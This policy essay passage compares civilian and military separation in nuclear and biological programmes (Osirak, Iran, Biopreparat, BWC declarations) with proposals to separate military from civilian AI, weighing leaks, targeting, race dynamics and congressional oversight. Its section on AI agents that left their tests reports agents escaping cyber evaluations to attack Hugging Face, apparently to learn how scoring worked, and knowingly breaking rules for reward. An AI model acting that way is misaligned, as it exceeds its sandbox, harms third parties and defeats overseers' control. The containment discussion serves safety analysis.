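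The ban has held for plutonium, but it does not cover tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes warheads more powerful. Half of any tritium stock decays in about twelve years, so a country with such warheads has to keep making it. The last American reactor that produced tritium for weapons shut down in 1988. Ten years later the Department of Energy chose to make it in power reactors belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, largely because this was cheaper than building a new facility.

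Since 2003 the Watts Bar power station in Tennessee has held rods containing lithium, some of which turns into tritium for nuclear weapons, while still supplying electricity to homes and businesses. Officials decided that the 1982 ban did not apply because it covers plutonium and enriched uranium but not tritium. Their legal case was reasonable, but the public had some reason to think that Congress had ruled out using commercial reactors for bombs.

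Labels on the fuel still restrict what the Watts Bar reactor can burn. Many foreign suppliers sell uranium or enrichment services only for peaceful use, and this condition stays with the material when it changes owners. The US government therefore has to find fuel for Watts Bar that carries no such condition. These conditions have proved harder to get round than the general idea that power stations are civilian.

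The American case is about as favourable to separation as any, with an open legislature, an industry that wanted it and a clear law. The government still partly breached the separation when it needed a material the law did not name and a civilian reactor was the cheapest way to make it.

### The bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build nuclear weapons and accepting IAEA safeguards. The reactor was officially civilian and not yet running.

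Israel did not believe that Iraq's reactor was civilian, as it was labelled. Iraq had bought an unusually large research reactor and had wanted weapons-grade uranium to fuel it, with little visible need for either. Israeli leaders feared that Iraq would eventually use the reactor to make plutonium, and that inspectors would miss this or be expelled. They also thought a single bomb could destroy much of a country as small as theirs, so even a modest suspicion was enough for them to act. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned Israel's attack on the reactor.

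The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no organised weapons programme before the attack on its Osirak reactor. She used Iraqi sources that had become available after the American invasion, and her work challenged the long-standing view that the attack had worked as a preventive measure. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French staff and inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein committed far more money and people to a secret programme based on enriched uranium. Inspectors learned how large it had become only after the 1991 Gulf War.

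Defenders of the attack have a serious reply, since recordings and documents from Saddam's government suggest that he wanted nuclear weapons to use against Israel well before 1981. The attack may therefore have changed his method more than his aim. Iraq also found it difficult to enrich uranium, and still had no bomb in 1991, when war and then inspections ended the effort. With a working reactor, it might have expelled the inspectors and built a bomb sooner.

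Both accounts could be partly right, since an attack can delay a weapon and also make the attacked state more determined to build one. There is strong evidence that Iraq's programme became more intense and more secret after 1981. The claim that Osirak would have produced a bomb without the attack is harder to support, because Iraq would have had to deceive or remove people who were in the building.

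### The attacks on Iran

Iran declared its enrichment programme civilian, and IAEA inspectors regularly measured its stocks. The label was already in doubt because Iran had built enrichment plants without announcing them, including one inside a mountain at Fordow that Western governments exposed in 2009. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a level for which it had no convincing civilian use. With further enrichment, this would have been enough for about ten bombs.

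The world knew that figure because inspectors could establish how much material Iran had declared and where it was. Their measurements made the alarm more precise but could not show what Iran's leaders would decide to do with the material, which remained in dispute. American intelligence agencies had assessed in March that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel claimed to have evidence of work towards one.

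Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. All three were under safeguards. Neither country attacked the power reactor at Bushehr during the campaign. Russia supplies the reactor's fuel and is meant to take it back after use. That arrangement made the reactor much less useful for weapons, though fear of spreading radiation would have been reason enough to spare it.

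Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel had lost an independent count of the material they feared most. When they attacked again in 2026, inspectors had still not been able to return to the bombed enrichment sites. Nobody yet knows whether Iran will follow Iraq and build a secret programme.

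Osirak and Iran are unusual cases. Dozens of countries run inspected reactors that nobody has attacked, and in many of them inspection probably helps keep neighbours calm. Most of those countries also have no rival willing and able to bomb them. Where a rival already feared for its survival, a civilian label backed by inspections did not prevent an attack.

### What carries over to AI

India's experience with uranium applies quite directly to advanced chips. Suppose a country has 200,000 chips of its own, all in civilian data centres, and other countries agree to sell it another 150,000 on condition that inspectors can monitor them. It installs the imported chips in civilian centres and moves 150,000 of its own to a closed military site. The civilian economy has as much computing power as before, and the imported chips pass every inspection. To prevent this, the sellers would have to ask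 for a count of all the country's chips, including the military ones. India would not accept anything similar for its nuclear material.

The arrangement at Tarapur would probably have an AI counterpart too. A data centre could do civilian work under inspection one month and military work without inspection the next. This would suit a government that could not afford two sites, but inspectors would have to confirm that nothing from the civilian work, such as a trained model, remained when the military work began. That would be harder than at Tarapur, where inspectors could measure the fuel entering and leaving.

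The Separation Plan also suggests that a programme's owner should not be the only one to decide what counts as civilian. India's officials used a definition based on national security, which no outsider could check. A rule based on what a site can do would be closer to the 1946 panel's approach, but it would also cover much ordinary business. The panel accepted that for uranium mines, but few governments would hand their largest commercial data centres to an international agency.

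The comparison is weakest for the models themselves. Taking 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves a shortfall that a careful inspector might notice, but copying a model leaves none. A state also has to choose between using the same plutonium in a warhead or in a power station, while one model can serve both a hospital and a weapons laboratory.

Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how much material a bomb requires. The one dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a modern one may need about 4, so a limit set decades ago is still useful. AI has no agreed equivalent. Governments could count chips, but the number needed to train a model with a given destructive capability falls as developers find more efficient methods, so a limit that was cautious when negotiators agreed on it might be far too high a few years later.

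## What biological programmes show about declaring defensive work

Vaccine makers and weapons makers use much the same laboratories and methods, so biology is a closer comparison for AI than nuclear energy is. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but allows defensive research, and since 1987 its members have exchanged yearly declarations about their biological work. The Soviet Union filed these declarations while an officially civilian agency was developing weapons, and the United States left some secret defensive projects out of its declarations.

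### Why biology is closer to AI

Germs are harder to keep track of than plutonium because, like AI models, they are easy to copy. With enough food, bacteria that divide every half hour can multiply about a millionfold in ten hours, so someone could take a little from a freezer without leaving a shortage an inspector could measure.

Buildings and equipment reveal little about a programme's purpose. In their case study of biotechnology, Vaynman and Volpe note that ordinary drug-industry equipment can also produce biological weapons. Most past weapons programmes were small and hidden inside larger defensive projects.

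Defensive work is especially hard to tell from weapons work. An army that wants to protect its soldiers from anthrax has to grow the bacteria to test a vaccine, and it may spray germs into a sealed chamber to test masks and detectors. It may also alter the bacteria to find out whether an enemy could defeat the vaccine that way. All of this produces knowledge that would also help an attacker, as defensive work in cybersecurity does.

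The comparison has limits, because a large biological weapons programme eventually needs things that vaccine makers do not, such as bombs, outdoor test ranges and stockpiles. AI for hacking has no obvious equivalent that inspectors could look for. Biological weapons also stayed within a few specialised units, while armed forces use AI for a wide range of jobs, so inspections of military AI would probably expose more secrets.

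### A ban based on purpose

Article I of the convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The article doesn't list forbidden germs, so the ban also covers germs that nobody has discovered yet, and it still allows medical work. A vaccine laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax, but an army would struggle to justify keeping tonnes of it.

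Governments have to infer each other's purposes, and the convention has no inspectors to help them. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the negotiators left out verification because it would have required inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept. A member that suspects another can consult it, or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

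Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one a major power could break undetected. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, is more favourable. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. He may be right, though nobody can know how many states would have built these weapons without it.

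### The American renunciation

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities that had made them, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

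Destroying weapons is a more credible signal than making a promise because it requires a sacrifice. But American officials thought biological weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, so the sacrifice was smaller than it looked. The Soviet Union also had no way to confirm that a secret programme had not replaced the old one.

The army's defensive research stayed at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which had been the centre of the weapons programme. This kept experienced staff and specialised laboratories together, but a suspicious Soviet analyst could see army scientists studying the same diseases at the same base. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. The amount was far too small to suggest a weapons programme, but the discovery showed that a president's sincere declaration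 could be wrong.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and greatly expanded its weapons programme soon afterwards. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which CISSM describes as "an ostensibly civilian organization" in its summary of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Biopreparat managed a secret programme, code-named Ferment, that aimed to genetically engineer strains of disease that had never existed in nature.

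Biopreparat officially belonged to the civilian agency for the microbiological industry. Its vaccines and other medical products gave it an innocent explanation for its buildings and purchases. But military officers ran it, and the Ministry of Defence paid for the weapons work. Its scientists studied bacteria such as plague at Obolensk, near Moscow, and viruses including smallpox at Vector, in Siberia. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

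Former insiders have estimated that Biopreparat had at least 30,000 staff at dozens of sites, and that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet programme by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme any country has undertaken.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a separate military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The accident gave outsiders an early warning, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. In the 1990s investigators showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

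Western governments knew little about Biopreparat's weapons work until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States then pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, for access, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, a British member of the team, later wrote that the hosts kept the team out of plague laboratories and some test chambers by claiming these were in quarantine. At one site, Vector, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The visitors left convinced that they had seen parts of a weapons programme.

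In December 1991 a Soviet team visited American sites in return. It included Kanatzhan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, who by his own account had assumed that Nixon's announcement 22 years earlier was a cover for continued weapons work. He changed his mind when he saw what had become of the old weapons plants. The next year he moved to the United States, where he became known as Ken Alibek and described the Soviet programme in much more detail. He told this story after changing sides, so it should be treated with some caution, but it is a rare first-hand account of an inspection correcting a false belief.

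Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, but these ended within a few years in disputes over access, especially to Russian military laboratories. In 2012 Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the most important facilities were still closed to outsiders, and that Russia had made it a crime to reveal information about the old programme.

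Pasechnik and Alibekov revealed information that satellites could not, which supports the view that staff often provide the best evidence of a programme's purpose. But Biopreparat had been operating for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected.

### Why Soviet officials disbelieved Nixon

American intelligence agencies may have helped to convince Soviet leaders that Nixon was lying. Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue that American operatives spread false stories that a secret weapons programme had continued after 1969, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). They think this "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

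In 2000, Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, described one source of these stories. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the United States, gave Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme. The Americans apparently hoped to make the Soviet Union waste money. If this account is right, one part of the US government was secretly telling Moscow that the work had continued while another was publicly destroying the weapons.

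The false reports explain the growth of the anthrax work better than they explain the Soviet programme as a whole, which had begun in the 1920s. Ambitious Soviet biologists also promoted genetically engineered weapons, partly to get money for modern genetics. Russia's archives are closed, so historians cannot easily tell how much each influence mattered.

Soviet leaders also had reasons of their own to expect deceit. In his testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) says that from 1949 the Soviet Union repeatedly accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War, and that all of these accusations were fabricated. Leaders who invented evidence and hid their own weapons work could easily have assumed that their rival was doing the same.

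### The yearly declarations

The convention's confidence-building measures are the closest precedent for labelling AI programmes. Members agreed on them in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and expanded them in 1991. Every April, each government is supposed to describe its biodefence programme, any past offensive or defensive programmes, its main research laboratories and its vaccine plants, and to report unusual outbreaks and relevant laws.

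Participation has improved but is still far from complete, based on figures from a 2025 background paper by the convention's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, and from the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Returns submitted in 2024 | 113, a record at the time |
| Returns submitted by 12 September 2025 | 108, from 189 members |
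| Share of returns open to the public in August 2025 | 35 per cent |
| Members that had never submitted one by August 2025 | 35, down from 62 in 2020 |

The unit had received 102 returns when it calculated the public share, so only about 36 of the 189 members had published one that year. Other governments can read the restricted returns. But when the unit polled about 60 national officials who deal with the convention at a 2024 workshop, only 7 per cent said they regularly read other countries' returns, and 29 per cent said they never did.

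For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 53 experts, most of them from national delegations. They conclude that the declarations have not meaningfully increased confidence that members are obeying the treaty. They blame low participation, doubts about whether the declarations are complete, restricted access and a lack of analysis. Nobody has the formal job of comparing or summarising the declarations, and officials who have not read a declaration cannot be persuaded by it. Neither the interviews nor the poll measured what governments believed before and after reading one.

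Even if more people read the returns, false ones would still be a problem. The Soviet Union took part from the first year, 1987, when Biopreparat was at or near its peak. Taking part required it to give up very little, because an official could fill in a misleading form about as easily as an honest one. Feakes told members that the system was never meant to assess compliance, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports broad agreement that the returns are not detailed enough to assess it.

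The declarations still have some value. CBW Events notes that preparing one makes ministries talk to each other and helps a government check that it knows what its own laboratories are doing. Other governments can also compare the declarations with later evidence. If a defector describes a laboratory that his government did not declare, the government has to explain the omission.

Members are now negotiating improvements. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says that procedural deadlock prevented them from adopting a final report in 2025. In August 2026 they provisionally agreed on the section about declarations, but any member can still block the whole report at the last session, due in December.

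### The secret American projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb to find out how well it worked. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention, and had used it to grow harmless relatives of anthrax. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

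Each project had a believable defensive purpose, since the United States had recently learned how large the Soviet programme was. The bomb was the hardest to defend legally because Article I allows germs and toxins for protective purposes but makes no such exception in its clause on weapons. Government officials had disagreed about the bomb's legality. Supporters replied that a copy built to study a threat was not designed for hostile purposes. Critics thought the United States would never have accepted that explanation from Iran or Iraq.

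The United States had filed yearly declarations about its biodefence programme without mentioning these projects. The form calls for a summary of the "principal" research, so officials could argue that they could leave out small projects. They also had good reason to keep the results secret, because an enemy could use them to find weaknesses in American defences. But the government could have declared the projects and their purpose without publishing the results.

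The secrecy also did wider harm. In July 2001 the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to the convention. Officials told the *New York Times* that protecting projects like these was a significant reason. The administration also raised the serious objections that the agreement would expose companies' secrets and fail to catch cheats. But after the revelations, other countries had more reason to suspect that the United States was hiding other projects.

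A government that trains an AI model to attack power stations in order to protect its own will face a similar choice. Declaring the model would tell rivals that the government has it. If the government doesn't declare the model and rivals discover it, they may not believe that it was for defence.

### The laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed to have found a secret military biological programme there, paid for by the Pentagon. The Pentagon had funded Ukrainian laboratories since 2005 through a programme that grew out of efforts to secure the former Soviet Union's weapons. The programme paid for safer storage of dangerous germs and better detection of disease outbreaks. Russia had also worked with it for years.

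Russia presented documents about the laboratories, but independent biologists, including some Russians, said the documents described ordinary public health work. The UN's disarmament chief said the organisation knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia also made some far-fetched claims, such as that the laboratories had studied how to spread disease with migrating birds.

Russia called a special meeting of the convention's members in September 2022, but it ended without agreement. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, the first time any member had used the convention's procedure for such a request. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the Council's other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

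The timing, the weak evidence and the long history of fabricated Soviet accusations suggest that the campaign was mainly deliberate propaganda. Some Russian officers may still have believed the accusation, because the Pentagon had paid for the laboratories, some of them near Russia's border, and anyone who remembered Biopreparat knew that a health institute could hide weapons work. The Pentagon's name was also useful for propaganda, because Russia could cite the real funding to support a false story.

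Funding the laboratories through a health ministry or an aid agency might have reassured undecided governments and members of the public who had heard only that the American military was paying for germ laboratories. It probably would not have stopped Russia's accusations, since Russian officials also accused USAID, the American civilian aid agency, and private foundations of taking part. The Pentagon also had practical reasons to pay, since it had the money and experience in securing old weapons sites.

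Russia has since proposed that members declare military biomedical work they do in other countries, and CBW Events reports that it was still pressing for this in August 2026. The idea is reasonable even if the motive is partly propaganda. Such a declaration would have done the United States little harm, since much of the information was already public, and it would have shown other governments that the United States was not hiding the work. However, Russia could have quoted it as an admission.

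### Mixing, secrecy and bad faith

Bad faith was the main cause of the Biopreparat deception. Mixing medical and weapons work made the deception easier, but a rule requiring separate organisations would not have prevented it, because Biopreparat was already a separate, officially civilian organisation that the Soviet Union used as cover. Regular access to its laboratories and staff might have exposed it sooner.

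The American projects of 2001 aroused suspicion mostly because they were secret, and the government could have declared more about them without giving away the results. Keeping defensive research at Fort Detrick contributed to Soviet disbelief after 1969 by making a hidden programme easier to imagine. But the false intelligence reports were probably more damaging, and moving the research elsewhere would not have corrected them.

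In Ukraine, a military agency paid for civilian health work at laboratories. This is the clearest case in which mixing military funding with civilian work caused trouble by itself. Funding from a civilian agency would have made the label accurate, and such a change is worth making if it costs little. But it could have reassured only people who wanted to know what the laboratories were for.

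## Whether separation lowers the risk or spreads it

Separating military AI from civilian AI could make weapons work harder to steal and give an attacker less reason to hit civilian data centres. But it would also create a second programme that could leak, give an enemy a short list of targets, and lead rivals to think they may need a weapons programme of their own. Separation is worth having only if it lowers the overall risk, which depends largely on how much destructive capability stays in civilian models.

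### Theft and leaks

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, so one theft could give a terrorist group or a foreign state everything the model can do. Separation lets a state put its most dangerous work behind tighter security than an ordinary company could tolerate. It also creates another organisation whose staff, computers or suppliers could leak the weights.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a mixed programme has a 4 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, and the state splits it into a civilian programme and a smaller military one. The civilian programme still has thousands of employees and customers, so its chance stays at 4 per cent, while the military programme's is 2 per cent. If the civilian model keeps its destructive capability, a leak from either programme is dangerous, and the yearly chance of at least one is 1 − (0.96 × 0.98), or about 5.9 per cent.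 If the civilian model lacks that capability, only a military leak is dangerous, and the chance falls to 2 per cent.

| Arrangement | Chance of a dangerous leak in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed programme | 4% | 34% |
| Two programmes, both with destructive capability | 5.9% | 46% |
| Two programmes, only the military one with destructive capability | 2% | 18% |

A thief might be able to restore a missing capability by retraining the stolen model. With these numbers, separation lowers the risk as long as thieves could do this in fewer than about half of civilian leaks. Developers have been better at keeping specialised biology out of models than at keeping out hacking skill, so separation might lower the risk from pathogens but not from cyberattacks.

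The calculation assumes that the two programmes leak independently. If the same spies or the same faulty software could expose both at once, the figure for the second arrangement would be closer to 4 per cent than to 5.9.

A state could also reach 2 per cent without separation, by guarding the mixed programme as strictly as the military one. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that extreme security is expensive and may put off the most talented researchers. It can include air-gapping, which means keeping computers off outside networks, and intense surveillance of staff. A company that serves millions of people online could hardly work this way. Separation would confine the burden to a small part of the country's AI work. Even so, 2 per cent may be optimistic, since Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy.

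Better security could also frighten a rival state. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for any American attempt to build superintelligence. If adversaries can steal the results, they will keep pace and the United States will lose its lead. If they can't, they may decide they have to attack. Tight security around a military programme is useful against terrorists, but it may make a rival government that can't see inside more afraid of learning about an advance too late.

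### Targets for attack

Under the laws of war, attackers may aim only at military objectives, but a data centre that serves both an army and a hospital can count as one. If the army moved its work elsewhere, an enemy would have a weaker legal case for bombing the hospital's computers and less to gain from it. A credible civilian label could also protect a site in peacetime by helping its work look harmless, though a military label would make a site look more threatening. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity".

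Where governments put data centres also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues advise building AI infrastructure far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. The Trump administration has considered having private investors build data centres on Army bases, an idea CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* mentions with approval. The bases have guards and spare land, but a commercial data centre inside one would be hard to present as civilian.

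Labelling military sites may make a limited attack on them look practical. An attack is harder now because there are so many AI-related targets; Mazarr and his colleagues put the number in the hundreds. A state that gathered its destructive work into three labelled sites would lose much of this protection.

The earlier inequality for when a rival is tempted to attack shows how large the change could be. Suppose a hostile programme would do a rival 100 units of harm. Attacking hundreds of data centres would leave the rival 60 units worse off and have a 20 per cent chance of stopping the programme. The attack would prevent at most 20 units of harm on average, so the rival would hold back even if it were certain that the programme was hostile. Attacking three labelled sites might leave it only 15 units worse off and have a 60 per cent chance of success. The rival would then be tempted to attack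 whenever it thought the chance of hostility was above 25 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that the centralisation strict security requires would make a project easier to destroy in a single attack. An adversary might gamble that a cyber or conventional strike would not escalate to nuclear war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which lagging countries regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players in a game don't have to live with the results, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do.

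A strike on the labelled military sites might also achieve less than the attacker hoped. It would destroy chips and kill staff, but the state could have copies of its models elsewhere and resume work in a civilian data centre within days. An attacker who expected this would have less reason to bomb only the military sites and more reason to bomb the civilian ones too. Labels would therefore protect civilian data centres best when the military work needed something those centres could not provide, such as a laboratory for handling pathogens. The attacker would also have to believe the civilian label. Israel did not believe Iraq's claim that the Osirak reactor was civilian when it bombed it.

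### The AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race towards artificial general intelligence. It recommended giving leading AI, cloud-computing and data-centre companies long-term government contracts and top priority for the supplies they needed. The programme would have had its own name, funding and public purpose, though companies would have done the work alongside their commercial projects. Although the commission wanted to win a race rather than reassure China, the dispute over its proposal is the fullest public argument about how rivals would react to a declared programme.

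According to Katzke and Futerman, supporters of such a project expect superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it. They think that a race is inevitable, that relying on cooperation with China could be dangerously naive, and that a coalition of democracies should therefore build it first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument at length, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

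Katzke and Futerman oppose the project but give an example that shows why the argument is persuasive. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead, which it considers equally bad. A government that cared mainly about its own survival would go ahead.

Their answer is that China's choice depends partly on what the United States does. If both countries would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, an American crash programme could cause the Chinese one that it was supposed to beat. They also argue that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would really give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival that saw the project coming would have good reason to attack it. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

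- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence was, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to.
- It might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that would use so much electricity and so many chips and researchers.
- Its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

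Hendrycks and colleagues object to such a race because they expect rivals to sabotage it, but they do want the United States to build AI-enabled weapons and make more of its own chips. They think rivals would react mainly to the aim of dominance. A declared programme with limited aims, such as protecting power stations from hackers, might therefore provoke them much less than a national race for supremacy.

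They also describe several companies' efforts to build superintelligence as "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way. If that is right, a government programme would change who was in charge more than it changed the technology. But rivals would find it harder to dismiss a presidential announcement than a company's ambitions.

There is little direct evidence of how rivals would respond. In October 2026, almost two years after the commission's report, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The recommendation alone does not seem to have provoked a visible crash programme, but a recommendation is much less alarming than a large budget. The Soviet response to the Space Shuttle suggests that governments may copy a programme even when they do not understand its purpose.

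Secrecy can provoke a build-up too. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States, and this helped to justify a rapid expansion of American missile forces. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. A rival that knew the size of a declared AI programme could at least match that size rather than the largest it feared.

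### Special Access Programs

Governments usually keep weapons research secret, and a separate programme could make this easier. In the United States it might become a Special Access Program, the Defense Department's regime for its most sensitive work. People can normally see classified information if they have the right clearance and need it for their jobs. A Special Access Program adds its own list of approved people and stricter rules for its buildings and computers. The Pentagon may publicly acknowledge such a programme but keep its contents secret, which amounts to a weak label, or it may hide the programme's existence.

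Programmes with "waived" status are the most restricted. The defence secretary can leave certain information about them out of the usual reports to Congress. On each of the defence and intelligence committees, only the chair, the senior member from the other party, the staff director and a designated security manager may then receive that information.

Patell and Guest propose reassuring rivals by ending waived status for AI-derived weapons programmes and promising to use the weapons only in response to aggression. They would also include the under secretary of defense for policy, who helps oversee such programmes, in diplomacy with rivals, so that rivals could talk to an official who knew what the programmes contained. Congress could write the ban on waivers into law if the need became severe enough.

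Foreign governments would not see what Congress learned, so they would benefit only indirectly. More members of Congress could object to an aggressive plan, and a president would find it harder to prepare one unnoticed.

Patell and Guest warn, however, that the reforms could lead rivals to expect new AI-derived weapons. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the United States is close to a decisive advantage and a 50 per cent chance that it would misuse one, which makes the combined danger 5 per cent. Suppose also that the United States would be twice as likely to make the reforms if it were close as if it were not. The rival should then raise its first estimate to about 18 per cent once it sees the reforms. Even if the reforms also halved its estimate of misuse to 25 per cent, the combined danger would fall only to about 4.5 per cent, because the rise in the first estimate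 would offset nearly all of the fall in the second.

A government could reduce this problem by applying the rules to all AI-derived weapons before it had any of serious concern. The change would then reveal little about its progress. A hurried reform just after a breakthrough would reveal the most.

Better oversight of weapons programmes would still leave gaps in oversight of how the weapons are used. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins. But in "extraordinary circumstances" he can tell only eight senior members, known as the Gang of Eight, and he can keep the information from everyone else on the committees by renewing that claim after 180 days. He can also begin an action without telling Congress and explain himself later "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law does not define. Patell and Guest think these exceptions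 could let a president withhold information from Congress indefinitely. They suggest setting a deadline, ending the 180-day exception and telling more committees when a covert action might amount to the use of force.

### Who controls the weapons

A separate programme could give a few people enormous power. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence gave a state a decisive advantage over other states, whoever controlled it would have a similar advantage over everyone else at home. A coup would be much easier, and preserving democracy would depend on the goodwill of one company, project leader or security agency. The danger is smaller for less powerful systems, but secrecy adds to it because the public cannot object to a programme it knows nothing about.

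Companies can check this power when they own the models. Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands, though it lost contracts as a result. A government that trained its own models would not need a supplier's consent. Many people would consider that an improvement, since voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. The change would be safest if Congress and the courts could still examine what the programme did.

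Separation could also make responsibility clearer. When an army adapts a company's model and something goes wrong, the company can blame the adaptation and the army can blame the original. If one organisation both built and used the model, Congress would know whom to question and whose budget to cut. But the Pentagon's current models start as copies of commercial ones, so separating only the final stage of development would leave much of this confusion.

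Separate military and civilian programmes would also compete for the few researchers who know how to test whether an advanced model will obey its operators. Military researchers could read what civilian ones published, but secrecy rules might stop them from sharing their own discoveries. If they found a flaw in a model that both programmes used, they might not be free to warn the company that built it. They might even have a reason to keep quiet if the same flaw existed in a rival's models.

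A military programme would have some safety advantages, because it could use fewer people, control access more tightly and work without pressure to release a product. Nuclear forces, for example, use permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Patell and Guest take these as evidence that armed forces can restrict the use of their own weapons, though the locks restrain individuals and not the military as a whole.

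Competition could outweigh these advantages. Katzke and Futerman expect that a race would shift money and people from research on controlling AI to work on making it more capable. Rendall and colleagues likewise fear a race to the bottom on safety. A programme that measured its success against a rival's would face this pressure whether or not it was separate from civilian work.

### AI agents that left their tests

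In 2026 AI agents in cyber tests reached computers outside those tests, most notably when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation scored results. Rendall and colleagues cite reports by METR, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

Putting such tests in a separate organisation or budget would not have kept the agents inside. A separate computing site with no connection to outside networks might have kept them in. Engineers could build imitation companies and power stations there for the agents to attack, though agents might behave differently on a real network.

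Even a disconnected site is not completely safe, because people have to bring in software and updates. The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iranian centrifuges whose control systems were not connected to the internet. It probably got in on a USB stick. Disconnecting a site would still make an accidental escape much less likely.

A rule requiring isolation for every dangerous cyber test, whoever ran it, would protect more people than a division between military and civilian work. Civilian developers also have to test their models' hacking skill, partly because they cannot reliably remove it. If only the military used isolated sites, civilian developers could still run tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack without isolation.

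A military label could also make an accident more dangerous. If an agent escaped from a company's test and damaged a foreign power grid, the company could show investigators its records and might persuade them that the damage was accidental. If the agent came from a declared cyberweapons programme, the victim would have more reason to suspect an attack, and the programme's owners might refuse to release the evidence that could clear them.

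Secrecy would also make it harder for others to learn from mistakes. OpenAI and METR published reports on the Hugging Face attack by the end of August. A military programme might have classified the same information, and other developers could then have repeated the mistake. A state that moved dangerous tests into a secret site would need a way to share general lessons with civilian developers, and a direct line to foreign governments for emergencies.

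### Limiting weapons and uses

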